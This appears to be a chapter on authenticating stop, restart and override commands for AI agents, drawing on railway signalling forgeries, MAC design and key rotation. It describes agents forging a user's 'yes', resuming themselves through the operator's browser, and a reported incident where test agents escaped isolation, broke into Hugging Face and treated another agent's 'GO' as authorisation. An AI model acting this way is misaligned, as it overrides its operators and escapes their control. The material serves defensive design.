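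A model can also write the user's side of a conversation. Suppose an agent asks, "Shall I delete the 5,000 old records?" and the model, instead of ending its turn, produces the marker for the user's turn and the words "Yes, go ahead". If the software feeds this text back as part of the conversation, it looks like a real approval. Developers can have the software cut off the output as soon as the marker appears, but that does not help if the agent shortens a long conversation and its summary wrongly records that the user agreed. A later step that receives only the summary cannot detect the error. The modem that obeyed its own computer's echo had the same weakness, since it checked which characters it received but not who had first typed them.

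### Comparing the remedies

Designers have three main ways to keep ordinary text from acting as a command. They can escape the trigger, which means altering it wherever it appears in ordinary text so it no longer works. They can accept it only from a labelled source, such as a message the software has recorded as the operator's. Or they can send commands over a separate channel that carries no ordinary text. The table compares the three methods across five mishaps.

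| Mishap | Escaping | Labelled source | Separate channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent quotes the trigger. | No effect, if the filter also covers output | No effect | No effect |
| The agent decodes a document and finds the trigger inside. | The trigger works, unless the filter runs again | No effect | No effect |
| The operator pastes in a log that contains the trigger. | No effect, if the filter covers pasted text | The trigger works | No effect |
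| The agent controls the operator's browser and sends the command there. | The trigger works | The trigger works | The trigger works |
| The network drops the operator's command. | The command fails | The command fails | The command fails |

**Escaping** is the easiest method to add to an existing system. Frichette recommends removing the refusal string from user input, retrieved documents and tool output before they reach the model. But a filter has to cover every route, and it can miss a trigger that arrives in two halves and is joined later. Escaping also fails Sandia's test, because changing the trigger means changing every filter. The list of forbidden phrases can also set off an agent asked to maintain it.

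With reserved tokens, the software can convert all outside text into ordinary tokens, even text that spells out a reserved token. It adds the reserved tokens itself, so it needs no list of dangerous documents. The model can still produce a reserved token in its own output, so the software must not treat one as proof that a user spoke. A model that has seen thousands of conversations may also react to the spelled-out marker as if it were real, even though the tokens differ.

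**Labels** work only if the software attaches them when a message arrives and keeps them separate from the text. A line in the text that begins "Message from the operator:" doesn't count, because an agent or a web page can write the same words. Even a correct label shows only who sent the text, not who wrote it, so the pasted log in the table still halts the agent. Accepting "stop" only when it is the operator's whole message partly fixes this. The agent then keeps running when an operator pastes 300 lines of log, but also when an operator types "stop, that's the wrong folder". For stop commands, it may be better to accept the longer message too and tolerate an occasional false stop.

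AutoGen can end a run after a particular agent responds, and developers can require a second condition as well, such as a message containing a certain word. Developers who combine these two should check that a single message has to satisfy both. Microsoft's documentation describes the conditions as stateful, meaning they remember earlier messages, so the run might end after one agent uses the word and the specified agent responds without it.

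AutoGen can also end a run when an agent calls a named function, such as "approve", instead of writing the word, so an agent can discuss approval without granting it. This works well for messages that should come from the agent, such as a report that its work is finished, but it is a bad way to record a human's permission because the agent can call the function at any time.

**A separate channel** avoids text triggers altogether. One example is AutoGen's external condition, which Microsoft suggests for "stop" buttons, but it can still act late. In a team of agents, the framework checks its conditions only after an agent has finished responding, and one response can contain many internal messages. An agent that is deleting records could therefore continue until its response ends, even after the operator clicks "stop". The receiver has to be able to interrupt a response, and run permits have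 to cover failures of the channel itself.

A separate channel also stays separate only while the agent cannot reach it. Many agents can now operate a browser, and one that works in the operator's own browser session may be able to click "resume" on the dashboard, which treats the click as the operator's. Giving the agent its own browser profile, without the operator's login, prevents this accident.

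For approvals, the channel has to extend to the tool that carries out the destructive action. When the operator clicks "approve", the dashboard can store an approval that names the action, such as deleting 5,000 particular records. The database tool then checks the stored approval and ignores the conversation, so the agent can't trigger the deletion by misquoting the user or inventing a "yes". Each approval also covers only the action it names, so approving one deletion doesn't authorize the next.

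Where a person has to type a restart command, requiring a new code each time helps prevent accidental restarts. If the server generates the code only after the agent has halted, the agent cannot have read it in a log or in its training data, and the code is useless once the restart is complete. The operator's device should display the code where no other running agent can read it. This does not protect against an outsider who intercepts the code.

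People will keep typing "stop" into the chat window even when other channels exist, because the window is already in front of them. The chat software can make this work by checking each user message before it reaches the model. If it finds a stop command, it sends a proper one to the receiver over the separate channel. The model may still see the word, but the halt doesn't depend on how the model interprets it.

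## Authenticating the sender

A separate channel keeps an agent's ordinary text from reaching the receiver, but it does not stop strangers from transmitting on that channel. Railways have had this problem for years, because anyone with a suitable radio can transmit to a train.

### Forged signals on three railways

Poland's radio-stop signal triggers the emergency brake on trains. It has no encryption or authentication, and instructions for producing it are public, according to a cybersecurity website quoted by Notes from Poland (2023). On the night of 25 August 2023, forged signals delayed more than 20 trains in the West Pomeranian province. That Sunday, three more signals stopped several trains in the north-east, and police arrested two men, one of them a police officer. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports that nearly 100 trains were stopped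 or delayed in at least four regions over the weekend.

The track operator said the August signals had not endangered passengers. In a later, more serious case, officers in Wrocław caught a 57-year-old man trying to stop a train on 3 April 2025. According to *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, a statement from Poland's internal security agency (ABW), he had been halting trains on the city's bridges for more than a year and risked causing a major disaster.

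Replacing the signal is slow. In a letter to parliament, Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), Poland's infrastructure ministry, explained that the track operator was replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that can handle a harder-to-imitate version of the signal. The operator planned to start analysing that version in 2025. It can switch off the analogue system only when GSM-R, a digital radio network for railways, is running. At the time, about 1,600 km of line had GSM-R equipment, and the current project covers 13,800 km. The ministry could not give a completion date because the operator and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule. The harder-to-imitate signal may still lack authentication, and if it is the same every time, replaying a recording of it will stop a train.

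On North American freight trains, a device at the rear exchanges radio messages with one in the locomotive and can apply the brakes. The messages carry a BCH checksum, a relative of the CRC. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, a US cybersecurity agency advisory, an attacker can create valid messages with a software-defined radio, which generates signals by computer. The attacker could then stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail, so the same weakness allows both a false stop and a missed stop.

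The flaw, CVE-2025-1727, affects every version of the protocol. CISA's advisory, updated on 18 September 2025, lists ten affected devices from three manufacturers. CISA had no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw, and an attacker would have to be within radio range. The Association of American Railroads is working on new equipment and protocols, but the advisory contains no replacement schedule. Siemens, which makes two of the devices, calls the new equipment the long-term solution. According to the headline of SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, the industry had known about the flaw for 20 years. The advisory repeats CISA's usual advice on firewalls and private networks, but these can't protect a radio receiver that accepts any message with a correct checksum.

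On 5 April 2026, the control centre of Taiwan's high-speed railway received an alarm that appeared to come from one of the maintenance department's handheld radios. The control centre halted trains, as its procedure required. Police say a student sent the alarm from home after recording the railway's radio traffic and copying its settings into his own radio.

Reports differ on how many trains stopped. Shan (2026), in *Student who allegedly disrupted rail network on bail*, cited a company statement that three trains made emergency stops. Four days later, Taipei Times (2026) reported that investigators had found the centre alerted four trains, and most other accounts also give four. One of the four may not have needed to brake, but no report confirms this. Four is the better figure for trains affected, because it comes from the investigation. The reported times are easier to reconcile, because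 20 minutes is how long services took to resume and 48 minutes is the delay to the four trains.

Reports also differ on what had stayed the same for 19 years. The Next Web's *A student with a laptop and a radio stopped four high-speed trains* states that the railway had not changed its cryptographic keys in that time, and Domino Theory says that this was reported. *Student Arrested in Taiwan for using SDR and Handheld Radios*, an article on a radio hobbyists' website, refers only to "parameters" and suggests that the system may have had no encryption at all. According to heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system*, the details of the break-in are unclear or still undisclosed.

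If the system had no encryption, it may have had no keys to change. Changing its channel settings and radio identifiers would then have kept an eavesdropper out only until they made another recording. Regular changes help only when the value is secret, and people can leak even secret values. Police allege that a friend gave the student some of the settings.

### Why a checksum cannot identify the sender

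A forger can compute a checksum as easily as the real sender can. Mixing a secret into a CRC does not prevent forgery. The three-bit CRC with the divisor 1011 shows why.

Let "run" be 0110 and "stop" be 1001. Their CRCs are 001 and 110. The sender and receiver share a secret value, 010, which they add to every CRC without carrying. The sender therefore transmits "stop" as 1001 with the checksum 100.

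A forger who knows neither the secret nor the original CRC can still turn this "stop" into "run". With this divisor, flipping all four data bits always flips all three bits of the CRC, whatever the secret is. The forger flips all seven bits and passes on 0110 with the checksum 011. The receiver calculates 001 for "run", adds the secret 010, gets 011 and accepts the message. A 32-bit CRC with a longer secret has the same weakness, because the effect of a change on the CRC depends only on which bits change.

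Industrial safety protocols have this weakness too. In *Exploring Network Security in PROFIsafe* (2009), Åkerberg and Björkman showed that an attacker on the network could change safety data without PROFIsafe's checks detecting it. PROFIsafe includes addresses and a message number in its CRC calculation, but these values are meant to protect against mix-ups, not to serve as secret keys. Åkerberg and Björkman proposed adding separate security modules that authenticate messages in transit without changing the safety protocol. A designer who uses an industrial safety protocol for an agent needs a similar layer.

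### What the tag has to cover

A MAC or signature protects only the data that go into its calculation. If a permit server computed a tag over the word "run" alone, an attacker could copy the word and its tag into a permit for any agent on any day. The tag therefore has to cover every field that the receiver relies on. For the permit designed earlier, the calculation is

tag = MAC(key, purpose, key number, sender, receiver, layout signature, request number, command, allowance).

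The new purpose field holds a code that means "this is a live run permit". Without it, a tag that the server made for something else could validate a permit. For example, if a company used the same key to authenticate log entries, an attacker who could get chosen text into the log might obtain a valid tag for bytes that also form a permit. Rehearsal messages need their own purpose code for the same reason, or preferably their own key.

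Fields need fixed lengths or clear boundaries. If the server simply joined numbers written as text, agent 1 with request 23 and agent 12 with request 3 would both produce "123" and have the same tag.

The request number also has to change now that the design must account for attackers. The earlier version counted up from a random 32-bit number, which is enough to deal with old messages in a queue. But an attacker who recorded every permit for a year would have 39 million of them. After a restart, the receiver's new starting number has about a 0.9% chance of matching one of the recorded permits. If it does, the attacker could play back the old permits in order, one for each new request. An attacker who can also crash the machine can force more restarts and keep trying.

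A second weakness of counting is that request numbers are predictable. An attacker who expects the receiver to reach request 80,000 in a few hours can send the server a fake request with that number now and keep the genuine "run" permit it returns. If the operator stops the agent in the meantime, the attacker can deliver the stored permit when the receiver reaches that request. The tag would be correct, and the permit would appear new because the receiver measures a permit's age from the time of its own request.

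Both attacks fail if each request carries a new random 128-bit number, which nobody can predict and will not repeat in practice. Adding a tag to the requests would also prevent the second attack, but not the first. With the longer request number, a one-byte purpose, a four-byte key number and a 16-byte MAC tag, the reply grows from 47 bytes to 80. A typical digital signature takes 64 bytes instead of the tag's 16, bringing the reply to 128 bytes.

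The receiver checks each reply in a fixed order.

1. It recomputes the CRC. A mismatch usually means noise.
2. It recomputes the tag with the key that the message names and compares all 16 bytes. If the CRC is right but the tag is wrong, the likely causes are a forgery or the wrong key.
3. It checks the purpose, the sender, the receiver and the layout signature.
4. It looks for the request number among its own requests from the last 3.5 seconds and rejects a "run" if it has already accepted an answer to that request.
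5. It carries out the command and records that the request has an answer.

The receiver must check a message's tag before recording anything as answered or out of date. Otherwise, an attacker could answer each request with a forged message before the genuine reply arrives, and the receiver would discard the genuine reply as a repeat. In a protocol with counters, a single forged message with a very high number could make the receiver reject every later command as old.

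The comparison in step 2 should take the same time whether the first byte is wrong or only the last. If the receiver stopped at the first wrong byte, an attacker who could measure the difference in time could find the tag one byte at a time. For a 16-byte tag, this would take at most 16 × 256, or 4,096, guesses if the receiver allowed repeated attempts on the same message.

A command needs a separate tag even when it is sent over TLS, the protocol that encrypts and authenticates web connections. TLS protects a message only between the two programs at the ends of a connection. A cloud provider often ends the connection at a machine that distributes traffic, and a queue or another service may handle the message after that. Any of these could change "stop" to "run". The permit server should therefore compute the tag and the receiver should check it, and nothing in between should be able to make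 a new one. If the tag is a MAC, the agent must not be able to read the receiver's key, because anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one.

### Guessing a tag

An attacker without the key can guess by attaching a random tag to a command. Each guess has a 1 in 2ᵗ chance of matching a tag of t bits. The table assumes that every receiver checks 100 guesses a second, or 8.64 million a day. With a 32-bit tag, the chance that one of a day's guesses succeeds is 8.64 million divided by 4.29 billion, or 0.2%.

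| Tag length | Chance of success in a day, one receiver | Average time to success, one receiver | Average time to success, any of 10,000 receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | Almost 100% | 11 minutes | 0.07 seconds |
| 32 bits | 0.2% | 1.4 years | 72 minutes |
| 64 bits | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.8 billion years | 580,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3 × 10⁻³² | 10²⁹ years | 10²⁵ years |

A 32-bit tag might be enough for one agent on a quiet network, but not for a fleet, because an attacker who wants to free any one of the agents can send guesses to all of them at once. A 64-bit tag solves this problem. The 128-bit tag in the design above is longer than needed to resist guessing, but permits are so small that 16 bytes add little overhead.

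Some designers keep a short tag and limit the guesses instead. For example, a receiver could ignore all messages for 15 minutes after five wrong tags. This would limit an attacker to 480 guesses a day, and the chance of guessing a 32-bit tag would drop to about one in nine million per day.

If the agent runs until it receives a stop command, this lockout is dangerous. An attacker who sends five messages with invalid tags every 15 minutes can keep the receiver locked nearly all the time, so that it ignores the operator's genuine stop command. Counting failures separately for each network address only partly fixes this, because on many networks an attacker can fake the real server's address.

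With run permits, the same lockout causes a false stop, because the receiver ignores genuine permits too. This is the safer failure for most agents, but it lets an outsider halt an agent with five messages. The better solution is to make the tag long enough that the receiver can check any number of guesses without locking. Failed checks should still raise an alarm. As with the Sandia signal, a lockout is more reasonable for restart commands.

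A flood of forged messages can also use up the receiver's processing time. Checking a MAC on an 80-byte message takes an ordinary processor around a microsecond, while checking a signature takes perhaps a hundred times as long. Before checking signatures, a receiver can discard replies whose request number doesn't match any recent request, as long as it records nothing about them. This removes forgeries from anyone who cannot read the requests.

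### The collision attack on EuroRadio

An attacker can also defeat a MAC without guessing. EuroRadio is the layer of European train control that authenticates messages between a train and the radio block centre. In 2017, Chothia, Ordean and colleagues showed in *An Attack Against Message Authentication in the ERTMS Train to Trackside Communication* that someone who observes two different messages with the same tag could then forge commands to a train.

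EuroRadio's MAC uses DES, a cipher from the 1970s that encrypts 64 bits at a time. The sender divides the message into 64-bit blocks and encrypts the first. It then combines the result with the second block, encrypts again, and repeats this to the end of the message, using stronger encryption only at the last step. Each step passes only a 64-bit value to the next, however long the message is, so two different messages can produce the same value by chance, which is called a collision.

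Collisions are much more likely than lucky guesses because any two messages can collide. Among n messages there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching, so the chance of at least one collision is roughly n²/2⁶⁵, as long as that figure is small.

| Messages under one key | Chance of a collision | Chance that as many random guesses include a correct tag |
|---|---|---|
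| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 610 million | 1% | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 5.1 billion | 50% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A collision helps the attacker because the early steps all use one 56-bit DES key. If two messages end with the same tag, their intermediate values must also have matched just before the last step. The attacker can test keys on the two messages until one produces this match, and specialised hardware can try all the 56-bit keys. With this key, the attacker can construct a new message that reaches the same intermediate value as a genuine one and reuse the genuine tag, without learning the keys for the last step.

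Trains and radio block centres agree on new keys for each session, and a collision helps an attacker only if both messages used the same key. Chothia and colleagues saw no immediate danger, because sessions are short and carry little data. They estimated that an attacker who monitored every control centre in a country the size of the United Kingdom for 45 days would have a 1% chance of being able to take control of a train. The risk would grow if the railways used EuroRadio to send more data.

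Dividing traffic among many keys sharply reduces the risk. If a railway sent 610 million messages under one key, the chance of a collision would be 1%. Dividing them into 610,000 sessions of 1,000 messages, each with its own key, would reduce that chance to less than two in a hundred million. The fleet of 10,000 agents sends 12,500 permits a second, so with one shared key and this type of MAC, it would reach a 1% chance of a collision in under 14 hours. A single agent with its own key would take more than 15 years.

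The weakness comes from the 64-bit value inside the calculation combined with a short key, not from the 64-bit tag itself. With AES-CMAC, a MAC based on the current standard cipher, the blocks are 128 bits, and the fleet would need more than six million years to reach a 1% chance of a collision. HMAC-SHA-256, another common choice, carries 256 bits from one step to the next. A designer can shorten the final tag of either one to 64 bits and keep the protection against guessing shown in the earlier table.

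Lines that use GSM-R still rely on the old MAC. Europe plans to replace GSM-R with FRMCS, a railway radio system based on 5G, and the train control specifications adopted in 2023 provide for TLS on the new connection. TLS adds its own authentication with modern algorithms, and it encrypts the EuroRadio messages so that an eavesdropper has no tags to compare. The existing MAC can remain inside the TLS connection as a second check. Railways will switch one line and one train at a time, so old and new equipment will both be in use for years.

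### Issuing and rotating keys

In a fleet, each receiver should have its own MAC key. If all 10,000 share one, a thief who copies it from any machine can send "run" to every agent. The server doesn't have to store 10,000 keys, because it can calculate each one from a master key and the receiver's ID:

key for agent 12 = MAC(master key, ID of agent 12's receiver).

A thief cannot work backwards from one receiver's key to the master key. But the master key is now extremely valuable and should never leave the server or hardware module that protects it.

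With signatures, all receivers can store the same public key. If an attacker substituted a different key during installation, the receiver would obey the attacker and reject the operator. An administrator should therefore install the first key over a connection that neither the agent nor outsiders can tamper with, and check that the installed key's fingerprint matches the original's.

Rotating a key means replacing it on a schedule, even if nobody suspects a theft. If a thief takes a key at a random time and the operator replaces keys every 90 days, the stolen key works for 45 days on average. Without rotation, it works until somebody notices the theft. Regular rotation also limits the number of messages authenticated with each key and gives staff practice for replacing a stolen key quickly.

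To replace a key, the administrator first installs the new key on every receiver, keeping the old one in place, and checks that each receiver accepts a harmless test message authenticated with the new key. The server switches to the new key only after every receiver has passed this test, and the administrator then deletes the old key. Each message includes a key number, which the receiver uses to select the right key.

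If the server switched too early and 0.5% of 10,000 receivers had missed the update, 50 agents would halt for lack of valid permits. With stop on command, those 50 agents would keep working and nobody could stop them. The operator might not find out until an emergency, because a receiver with the wrong key behaves normally until a command arrives, which could take months.

The server also shouldn't send a new secret key protected only by the old one. A thief who has the old key and a recording of the exchange could read the new key, so the rotation would achieve nothing. Key systems usually either keep a separate long-term key just for delivering new ones or have the two ends agree on a new key by a method that leaves no secret in the recorded traffic.

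### Revoking a stolen key

If someone steals a key, the operator has to revoke it by telling the receivers to stop accepting it. An attacker can block this message like any other. A receiver that has lost its connection will keep accepting the stolen key, and the thief can use the key to send it permits. As with blocked stop commands, the remedy is expiry. Each key should expire after a short time unless the operator's side confirms it. The confirmation needs a different key, because otherwise the thief could renew the stolen one.

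The harm a stolen key can do depends on what it authorizes. A stolen permit key can keep an agent running after the operator has tried to stop it, so the receiver should reject that key at once and let the agent halt until a new key arrives. A stolen key that can only issue stops lets the thief halt agents, which is disruptive but usually less dangerous. Revoking a stop key without a replacement could leave the operator with no quick way to stop anything, so a receiver should refuse to delete its last working stop key until it has accepted a test message authenticated with a new one.

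This works only if the operator uses separate keys for "stop" and "run". The keys can then have different lifetimes, and different people can hold them.

### When a key expires during an emergency

Ordinary web software rejects expired credentials. If a developer reuses it to authenticate stop commands, the receiver will reject any command whose key has expired, even if the command arrives intact with a correct tag. For example, if the stop key expires at midnight and an operator clicks "stop" at 2 am, the agent will miss the stop.

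An expired key is much less suspicious than a revoked one, because only the date has changed. If an agent is safer halted than running, the receiver should obey a "stop" under an expired key and raise an alarm. The drawback is that someone who steals an old stop key can cause false stops until the administrator deletes the key. The receiver should reject "run" and "resume" under an expired key, because otherwise the expiry date would not limit how long a thief could use a stolen key.

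If 10,000 receivers all have permit keys that expire at midnight on 31 December and the renewal fails, the agents will stop within seconds of each other, during a holiday. Administrators can spread the expiry dates over several weeks and renew each key well before it expires. If the server first tries to renew a 90-day key on day 60, they have a month to notice and repair a fault.

Expiry also depends on the receiver's clock. If the clock jumps a year ahead, every key appears to have expired and the agent halts, although stop commands still work under the rule above. A clock that jumps back is worse because expired permit keys become valid again. The receiver can limit this by storing the latest time it has seen in an authenticated message and never treating an earlier time as the current time.

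The operator can keep an emergency key pair, valid only for stop commands, to use as a last resort. The private key stays offline in a safe, and every receiver stores the public key with no expiry date. Two people should know how to reach the safe at night. A thief who steals the private key can send false stops across the fleet until the operator replaces the public key on every receiver, but cannot use it to start an agent or keep one running.

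## Setting the proof required to stop, override and restart

A valid tag shows which key a command came from. The designer also has to decide how much proof the receiver needs before it acts. "Stop" and "resume" need different amounts because mistakes about them have different consequences.

### The cost of a wrong decision

Suppose a false stop costs a company $500 in lost work and a missed stop costs $50,000 in lost records. A "stop" of doubtful origin arrives. If q is the probability that it is genuine, obeying it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × $500, and ignoring it has an expected cost of q × $50,000. Obeying is cheaper when

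q > 500 / (500 + 50,000), or about 1%.

For "resume", the costs are reversed. Wrongly restarting the agent costs $50,000 and wrongly leaving it halted costs $500, so the receiver should obey only if q is above 99%.

A stop command still needs a tag. If stop commands are easy to forge, vandals will send more forgeries, and q will fall. Checking a MAC is quick and brings q close to 1. The lower threshold is a better reason to let one person issue a stop alone, or to accept a stop under an expired key, than to omit the tag.

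### Emergency stops without a MAC

In European train control, the EuroRadio layer adds a MAC to ordinary messages, such as permission to travel further along the track, but not to high-priority messages, which include emergency stops. To find out what an attacker could do with this exemption, Chothia and colleagues built a second version of their 2016 ProVerif model. After a train and a radio block centre have proved their identities and agreed on a session key, the train sends three messages, as in the first version, but without MACs, and the receiver does not check their timestamps.

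The researchers marked each sending and each receipt of a message as an event. They then used ProVerif to search for a received message that nobody had sent, which would show that the attacker could insert one. To find replays, they required a separate sending for every receipt. Further queries compared the order of the events.

| What the attacker tries | Ordinary messages | Emergency messages |
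|---|---|---|
| Insert a message | Fails | Succeeds |
| Replay a message | Fails | Succeeds |
| Change the order | Fails | Succeeds |
| Delete a message unnoticed | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Even in the second version, the attacker cannot learn the keys or pose as a train or a control centre, but can wait until a genuine session is open and then insert a stop, which the train accepts. The modelled messages travel from train to centre, the opposite direction to a real emergency stop, but a missing MAC has the same effect in both directions. Chothia and colleagues also assume that the attacker can insert data into the radio connection, which they note may be difficult on GSM-R and needs further study.

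They judged the flaw more disruptive than dangerous. A forged stop might not directly lead to a collision, but it can leave crews and trains in the wrong places. They called the problems they found moderately critical and saw no need for immediate fixes.

An attacker can make the disruption worse by timing the stop so that the train halts in a radio hole. The control centre then does not know what has happened and cannot cancel the stop. The driver has to follow special procedures until the train has coverage again, while other traffic waits.

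Deleting a genuine emergency stop is more dangerous, because the train could run past a danger point. A MAC does not protect against a blocked message.

Chothia and colleagues recommend adding a MAC to emergency stops and having the train check those messages before others. A damaged key could then make the train reject a genuine stop, so they propose voice radio as a fallback. This works because the driver can hear the order and apply the brakes. An AI agent has no driver, so its fallback has to be a person who can cut its power or revoke its credentials, such as a technician at the hosting company. That person needs a way to check who is calling, for instance by calling back on a number agreed in advance.

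Run permits further weaken the case for exempting stop commands from authentication. If the stop key is damaged, the operator can still halt the agent by withholding the permits it needs to keep running, so the receiver never has to obey an unauthenticated stop.

The 2016 analysis covers specifications from 2015, so it doesn't show whether emergency stops are still exempt under version 4.0.0. An assessor has to check which version a given line and its trains use. On lines that move to the new 5G-based radio, TLS would protect emergency stops even if EuroRadio still exempts them.

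### The case for easy stops

Factories put emergency-stop buttons where anybody can press them without a password, because the person closest to the danger may be a visitor or a new employee, and somebody can lose a hand in a few seconds. The same argument applies to agents, since the first person to notice that an agent is deleting the wrong records may be a customer-service worker with no special authority.

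However, a factory button stops only one machine, and the person pressing it has to be in the building, where colleagues can see them. Over a network, a stranger in another country could send stop commands to ten thousand agents at once. A false stop might cost only $500 per agent, but stopping all ten thousand would cost $5 million.

A stop timed by an attacker can also do far more harm than an average one. A thief who plans to break into a company's network could first halt the agent that watches for intruders. Someone with a grudge could halt an agent transferring money between two banks after the withdrawal but before the deposit. The $500 figure doesn't account for this kind of timing because it is an average over accidental stops.

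A sensible compromise is to require stronger proof for stops with a wider scope. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. With levels like these, a logged-in user could halt their own session without further proof, while halting an agent that other people depend on would require a key.

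### Three key holders

Suppose three people each have a private key for signing commands. Each person is unreachable 5% of the time and has a 1% chance per year of having their key stolen. For now, assume that these events are independent.

If any one holder may issue a command, it fails only when all three are unreachable, which has a probability of 0.05³. A thief needs just one of the three keys, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.99³. If two holders must agree, the command fails when at least two are unreachable:

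3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725.

The thief now needs at least two keys:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298.

| Holders who must agree | Chance that too few are reachable | Chance that a thief has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0125% | 2.97% |
| Two | 0.725% | 0.0298% |
| Three | 14.3% | 0.0001% |

Requiring a second holder makes forgery about 100 times less likely, but makes it 58 times more likely that a genuine command fails. Which matters more depends on the command. Suppose the agent needs one genuine stop and one genuine restart a year, and a thief with enough keys sends one forged command. With the costs of $500 and $50,000 from before, the expected yearly losses are:

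| Holders who must agree | Loss from stop commands | Loss from restart commands |
|---|---|---|
| One | $21 | $1,485 |
| Two | $363 | $19 |
| Three | $7,131 | $71 |

Requiring one holder to stop the agent and two to restart it therefore does the least harm. This doesn't depend on exactly how harmful each error is. With one emergency a year, one holder is better for stops as long as a missed stop does more than about four times as much harm as a false one. Two holders are better for restarts unless a forged restart does less than about a quarter as much harm as a delayed one.

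The two holders should sign the same text, such as "restart agent 12 after halt 31, before 14:20". Including the halt's number prevents someone from saving an approval and using it after a later halt. The receiver should check both signatures itself and confirm that they come from different keys. If a server checked them and then sent a single "resume" under its own key, a thief would need only that key to restart the agent. A "stop" that arrives after only one holder has signed should cancel the restart.

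### When the rule fails

Failures with a shared cause change these figures the most. If all three holders log in through one company's identity service, and it is down 1% of the time, the chance of missing a stop rises from 0.0125% to about 1%, which is 81 times as high. Adding more holders who use the same service wouldn't reduce that risk, and it would make forgery easier. With 20 holders who can each stop the agent alone, the yearly chance that a thief has at least one key is 18%.

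Shared weaknesses also undermine the rule for restarts. If the holders keep their keys in the same password manager, and it has a 0.5% chance of being broken into, the chance of a forged restart rises from 0.03% to 0.53%. A careless second holder raises it even more. If a thief can use one stolen key to send a restart request to a colleague who approves 90% of requests without checking them, the chance of a forged restart is about 2.7%, almost as high as with one holder.

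Restarts can also become too frequent for two people to approve each one. With the costs above, requiring one approval becomes cheaper than requiring two at about 410 restarts a year. An operator with that many restarts should first find out why the agent halts so often, because fewer false stops would solve the problem without weakening the rule.

Stopping a whole fleet may justify requiring two key holders, because fleet-wide emergencies are rare but a key is as likely to be stolen as one for a single agent. If a false stop and a missed stop each do 10,000 times as much harm as they would for one agent, requiring two holders becomes the better choice when such emergencies occur less than once every 24 years. Nobody can estimate that frequency well, but an operator can avoid relying on it by requiring the second holder only to end the processes. One holder could still pause the fleet, which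 would leave the agents' work and memory intact and so do much less harm than a shutdown if the command were false.

One holder should be enough to hand control of the medicine store's cooling from the agent to the backup thermostat, but shutting the agent down without the backup should require two holders.

### Overrides

A forged override that lets an agent exceed its payment limit can be as harmful as a forged restart, so this kind of override also needs two holders. One holder is enough to cancel a payment that an agent was about to make, because that command only removes an action. A useful test is whether the command makes anything possible that wasn't possible before.

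An incident in July 2026 shows how little proof an agent may accept for an override. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, agents escaped their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, coordinating through an improvised message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it recognised that it should not. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

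No human had approved anything. The other agent had no authority to lift the restriction, and anyone who could write to the board could have posted the same word. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help. But a check in the tool that carries out the action would not depend on the agent's judgement.

### Resetting without restarting

Under European machinery law, resetting a machine's emergency stop must not restart the machine. It may only make a restart possible, and someone must then give a separate start command. Without this rule, a worker who released the stop button on a press could set it moving while a colleague was still clearing a jam on the other side.

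For an agent, a reset should mean somebody has dealt with the reason for the halt. Suppose an operator stops the record-deleting agent while it has 2,000 deletions queued. If the reset also restarts the agent, it may delete those records before anyone has read the list. The permit server should keep returning "stop" after a reset, so that the operator can inspect the queue and remove the wrong deletions before two holders approve the restart. One person can do the reset, since it doesn't let the agent act.

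Acknowledging a communication error is also a kind of reset. An operator who clicks "acknowledge" on a dashboard full of network alarms may not know that an agent halted for another reason, so the click should not override a recorded stop.

A short loss of permits is different, because nobody has decided that the agent should halt. The agent can resume by itself when permits return, provided the server has no stop on record and the agent controls nothing that could injure a person. If every restart needed approval, one router failure could leave two people with 10,000 restarts to approve. The agent should still check what changed while it was halted, since another program may have edited the same records.

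### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed who bears the burden of proof when its monitoring system raises an alarm. An automated alert pages researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. They therefore don't have to prove that an agent is dangerous before they stop it.

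An agent that deletes ten records a second could delete 18,000 in the half hour while responders investigate. The alert may also take time to reach them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing alerts within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity. If both steps took the full time, the agent could delete 36,000 records. The rule would probably have been fast enough for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it would have been too slow to catch the agent that resumed within six minutes.

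The pause also depends on someone answering the page. A timer that halted the agent after 30 minutes unless a responder cleared the alert would remove this weakness, as a run permit does. OpenAI's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. The Next Web (2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 OpenAI told two members of Congress that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, but that the process still depended on people for the time being. In late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) still described a system with a human response after four automated layers.

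Automatic stops need a monitor that is right often enough. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a monitor that can stop a conversation when it finds a potential issue, and warns that it can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. Missed problems may be the larger concern, because making an agent easy to stop doesn't help against attacks that raise no alarm. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times, the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

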